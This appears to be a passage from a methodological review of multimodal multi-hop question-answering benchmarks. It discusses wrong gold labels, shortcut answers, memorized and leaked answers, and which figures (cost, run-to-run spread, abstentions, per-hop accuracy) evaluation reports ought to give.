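Sometimes the gold answer itself is wrong. Rajput and colleagues found typing errors and outdated facts among MultiModalQA's answers, including a film title given as "laughin" instead of "laughing". They corrected the answers they had found and scored the methods again:

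| Method | 7 billion parameters, before / after | 3 billion parameters, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MAMMQA | 67.56 / 71.58 | 52.12 / 55.24 |
| Step-by-step prompting with captions | 61.54 / 64.52 | 53.98 / 56.16 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 57.12 / 59.06 | 52.91 / 54.36 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 33.84 / 35.05 | 23.15 / 24.07 |

MAMMQA gained the most from the corrections with both models. With the smaller one, it moved from just behind Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning, to just ahead.

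Rajput and colleagues take this as evidence that their system is robust. But they made the corrections themselves, and they don't report how many answers they changed or how they found the errors. If they noticed the errors while reading the answers MAMMQA was marked wrong on, the corrections would favor MAMMQA even if they were all right.

For example, suppose 100 gold answers are wrong, and systems A and B each answer 60 of these questions correctly, with 40 in common. If researchers read only A's answers and correct the gold answer whenever A is right, they will correct 60 gold answers. A's score then rises by 60 questions and B's by 40, although both systems answered 60 correctly.

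Also, some outdated answers may not have needed correcting. MultiModalQA supplies tables from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and a system that reads them properly should give the answer that was true in 2020. Changing the label to a newer fact would penalize the system for reading the tables properly.

MAMMQA's gain of four points equals about 98 of the 2,441 development questions. If 4% of the labels in the test set were wrong, Talmor and colleagues should have found about six faulty questions in their human check of 145, but they found one. The outdated facts may explain part of this difference.

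A fairer method is to have people who haven't seen any system's replies check the labels on a random sample of questions against the supplied evidence. They can then estimate what share of all the labels are wrong. If 4% are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score only about 96%.

### Answers reached without the hops

A correct answer doesn't show that the system found the facts leading to it. Talmor and colleagues trained the BART model to answer MultiModalQA from the question alone, and it scored 15.3 on exact match. It did slightly better on cross-modal questions (16.9) than on single-modality ones (14.2). A model that received the supplied material without the question scored 7.4. Talmor and colleagues suggest that the question alone helped more than the material alone because a comparison question usually names one of its two candidates, which makes guessing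 easier.

Talmor and colleagues checked 50 compositional questions by hand and found that 46 required more than one hop. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. The check also covered only shortcuts in the supplied material, so a model that already knows which film has a certain poster can still skip a hop in a question that passed.

In *FCMR*, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 205 questions that need text, a table and an image. It scored 63.4 EM with everything supplied and 43.4 without the images. The 43.4 is not a closed-book score, because the model still had the text and tables.

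In one example, GPT-4o had to compare the penalty minutes of two ice hockey teams, one of which had a skull in its logo. Without the picture, it identified the Milwaukee Admirals from memory of their logo. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' memory of Wikipedia makes the benchmark easier than intended.

The example is convincing, but GPT-4o may have remembered less than its score of 43.4 implies. The only template with three modalities compares a candidate from the text with one from an image. A model that finds the text candidate and always gives it as the answer will be right about half the time without remembering any pictures, if both kinds of candidate are equally likely to be correct. Kim and colleagues' baseline, which chose a random word from the question, text or table, scored 0.0. Always choosing the text candidate would have been a more informative baseline.

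Rajput and colleagues ran their test without sources on ManyModalQA, although the caption of their table refers to MultiModalQA. The results therefore don't measure performance on multi-hop questions in particular. On image questions, GPT-4o mini got 57.3% right with the sources and 59.4% without them, which suggests that it made little use of the pictures.

Over the whole benchmark, the model's accuracy was 14.7 points higher with the sources. The sources may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones, so they could have helped with more than 14.7% of the questions. They could have helped with at most 33.5%, the share the model got wrong without them. Researchers can find the exact figure by comparing the model's answers to each question with and without the sources.

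### Memorized and leaked answers

A model may know an answer before it calls a tool. It may have learned the fact from Wikipedia, which helps real users but makes the question a poor test of tool use. It may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers in training, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it would do well on new questions.

An error in the gold answer can help show which of these happened. Rajput and colleagues say that step-by-step prompting sometimes reproduced MultiModalQA's wrong labels, which they attribute to memorization, but they don't count these cases. A reply of "laughin" would be strong evidence of memorization if the misspelling appeared only in the answer file, but if it was also in the supplied table, the model may just have copied it. Correcting the labels slightly raised the method's score, so it can't have earned most of its credit by reproducing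 the wrong ones.

A search agent can also find the answer online during the test. The system by Rajabzadeh and colleagues could use Google when its other tools failed, and MultiModalQA's development answers were already public. Research papers also print sample questions with their answers, as the original MultiModalQA paper does with the Ben Piazza question. An agent that searches for the question's wording could find that paper.

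The effect on the score depends on how many answers leak. If an agent's true accuracy is a and it finds the answer online for a share q of the questions, its score is a + q(1 − a), assuming the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. With an accuracy of 60% and leaks for 5% of the questions, the agent scores 62%. A two-point gain can change the ranking of two agents with similar scores, though it won't make a poor agent look good.

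To look for leaks, a developer can save every page the agent opens and search for the wording of the questions. Running the test again with the sites that host the benchmark blocked shows how much the score depended on them. These checks can miss leaks, since other sites may have copies and a page may discuss a question in different words.

### Tests that memory can't pass

*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions about data that models were unlikely to have learned, including recent flight records and a diary of events in the lives of invented people. Models could use 13 tools, such as a calculator and a program for filtering tables.

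ChatGPT first suggested templates for the questions. Templates that ChatGPT could answer more than half of the time without tools, such as one about the distance between two airports, were removed. The remaining templates were filled in with values from the data, and a program calculated the answers.

| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without tools | 5.6% | 2.0% |
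| ReAct with GPT-3 | 43.1% | 5.1% |
| ReAct with GPT-3.5 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Without tools, ChatGPT answered almost no questions correctly, so most of the ReAct systems' correct answers must have come from using the tools. The mathematics questions were an exception. Zhuang and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT had failed to solve, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. In the test, ChatGPT solved 26% of these problems without tools, and the best ReAct system solved 32%.

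This protection also weakens over time. One sample question is about a flight in January 2022, which was recent for the models of 2023 but not for those of 2026. The questions and answers are also online. Researchers who use ToolQA with a newer model therefore need to repeat the closed-book test on that model.

*FCMR* uses company reports, tables and charts instead of Wikipedia. Each question has three statements, and the model must pick out exactly the true ones, so there are eight possible answers. On the 714 hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 14.7% without the charts, close to the 12.3% expected from guessing.

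The model scored only 24.4% even with the charts. A model that struggles with the complete question will do badly when part of it is missing, so the low score without the charts is not very strong evidence that memory didn't help. The charts added about 10 points, while the images in MultiModalQA added 20.

A fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, prevents an agent from finding leaked answers on the web during the test, but the model can still use answers it learned in training. New questions about recent events solve that problem for a while, but each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

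Researchers can remove evidence from any benchmark to find out which evidence a model needs, as long as they try enough combinations. Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on CrossModalQA with no evidence, only the gold articles, only the gold images, and both. Such a test can show which questions the model answers from memory and which require the articles, the images or both. *FCMR* removes only the images, so it can't show what the model would have answered without the text and tables.

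### What to report besides accuracy

A report on a system should give the calls it makes, the cost and the time per question. These figures show what each improvement costs, and no single one of them is enough. Mezzi and colleagues report the following averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Method | Calls to the model | Cost per question | Time per question | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 1 | 6.3 cents | 18 seconds | 87.4 |
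| MAMMQA | 7 | 24.4 cents | 12 seconds | 83.3 |
| EDMA | 165 | 27.4 cents | 180 seconds | 88.9 |

EDMA makes over 20 times as many calls as MAMMQA but costs only slightly more, because MAMMQA sends the model much more material in each call. EDMA costs $21.10 more per 100 questions than step-by-step prompting, which is about $1 for each additional exact match but about $14 for each point gained with the judge. The call counts include only calls to the language model, so a system that also uses outside tools should report its tool calls separately.

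Repeated runs show whether a difference between systems could be due to chance. Mezzi and colleagues ran each method ten times with a setting meant to make the model's output as predictable as possible. The EM scores still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for EDMA with Claude and 2.5 for a simple prompt. Step-by-step prompting scored 61.4 in their main comparison but averaged 57.8 over the ten runs.

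Repeating a test can also reveal reporting mistakes. Kimi K2.5 scored 39.4 EM with a simple prompt in the main comparison but averaged 61.9 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Variation between runs can't explain a gap that large, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. If EDMA's score of 82.8 comes from 500 questions, it has a standard error of √(0.828 × 0.172 / 500), or about 1.7 points, because a different 500 questions might have been easier or harder. A report should therefore give the number of questions along with the spread over runs.

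Comparing a model's score with tools to its closed-book score, meaning its score without them, shows how much of its accuracy depends on the tools. Both scores have to come from the same model and the same questions, since a stronger model remembers more. The most useful comparison counts the questions that the model gets right only with tools, only without them, both ways or neither way. The questions it gets right only without tools would show the harm done by bad search results, which the overall accuracy hides.

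Accuracy per hop shows which part of a system needs work. On the questions that EDMA got wrong with Claude, its intermediate answers were right 96% of the time, but EDMA combined the evidence correctly only 8% of the time. With Nemotron, the intermediate answers were right on only 30% of the questions it got wrong. A developer using Claude should therefore work on how the system combines evidence, while one using Nemotron should first improve how it reads each source.

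MultiModalQA makes this kind of check fairly easy because it includes the intermediate answers. For other benchmarks, people may have to read the trajectories. When Zhuang and colleagues did this for ReAct with GPT-3.5 on ToolQA, they attributed 45% of the errors on easy questions to wrong tool inputs and 18% to using the wrong data source.

A report should also give separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If two systems have 60% accuracy, but one answers the other 40% of questions wrongly while the second answers 10% wrongly and abstains on 30%, the first gives four times as many wrong answers. Rajput and colleagues say that Tree of Thoughts often gave wrong answers with high confidence and often called answerable questions unanswerable. Both errors get the same exact match (EM) score of zero.

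Every question in MultiModalQA has an answer, so a model never earns credit for abstaining. A proper test of abstention requires some questions whose evidence is missing. The closed-book score is useful here too, because a model may remember the answer to a question that the researchers meant to be unanswerable.
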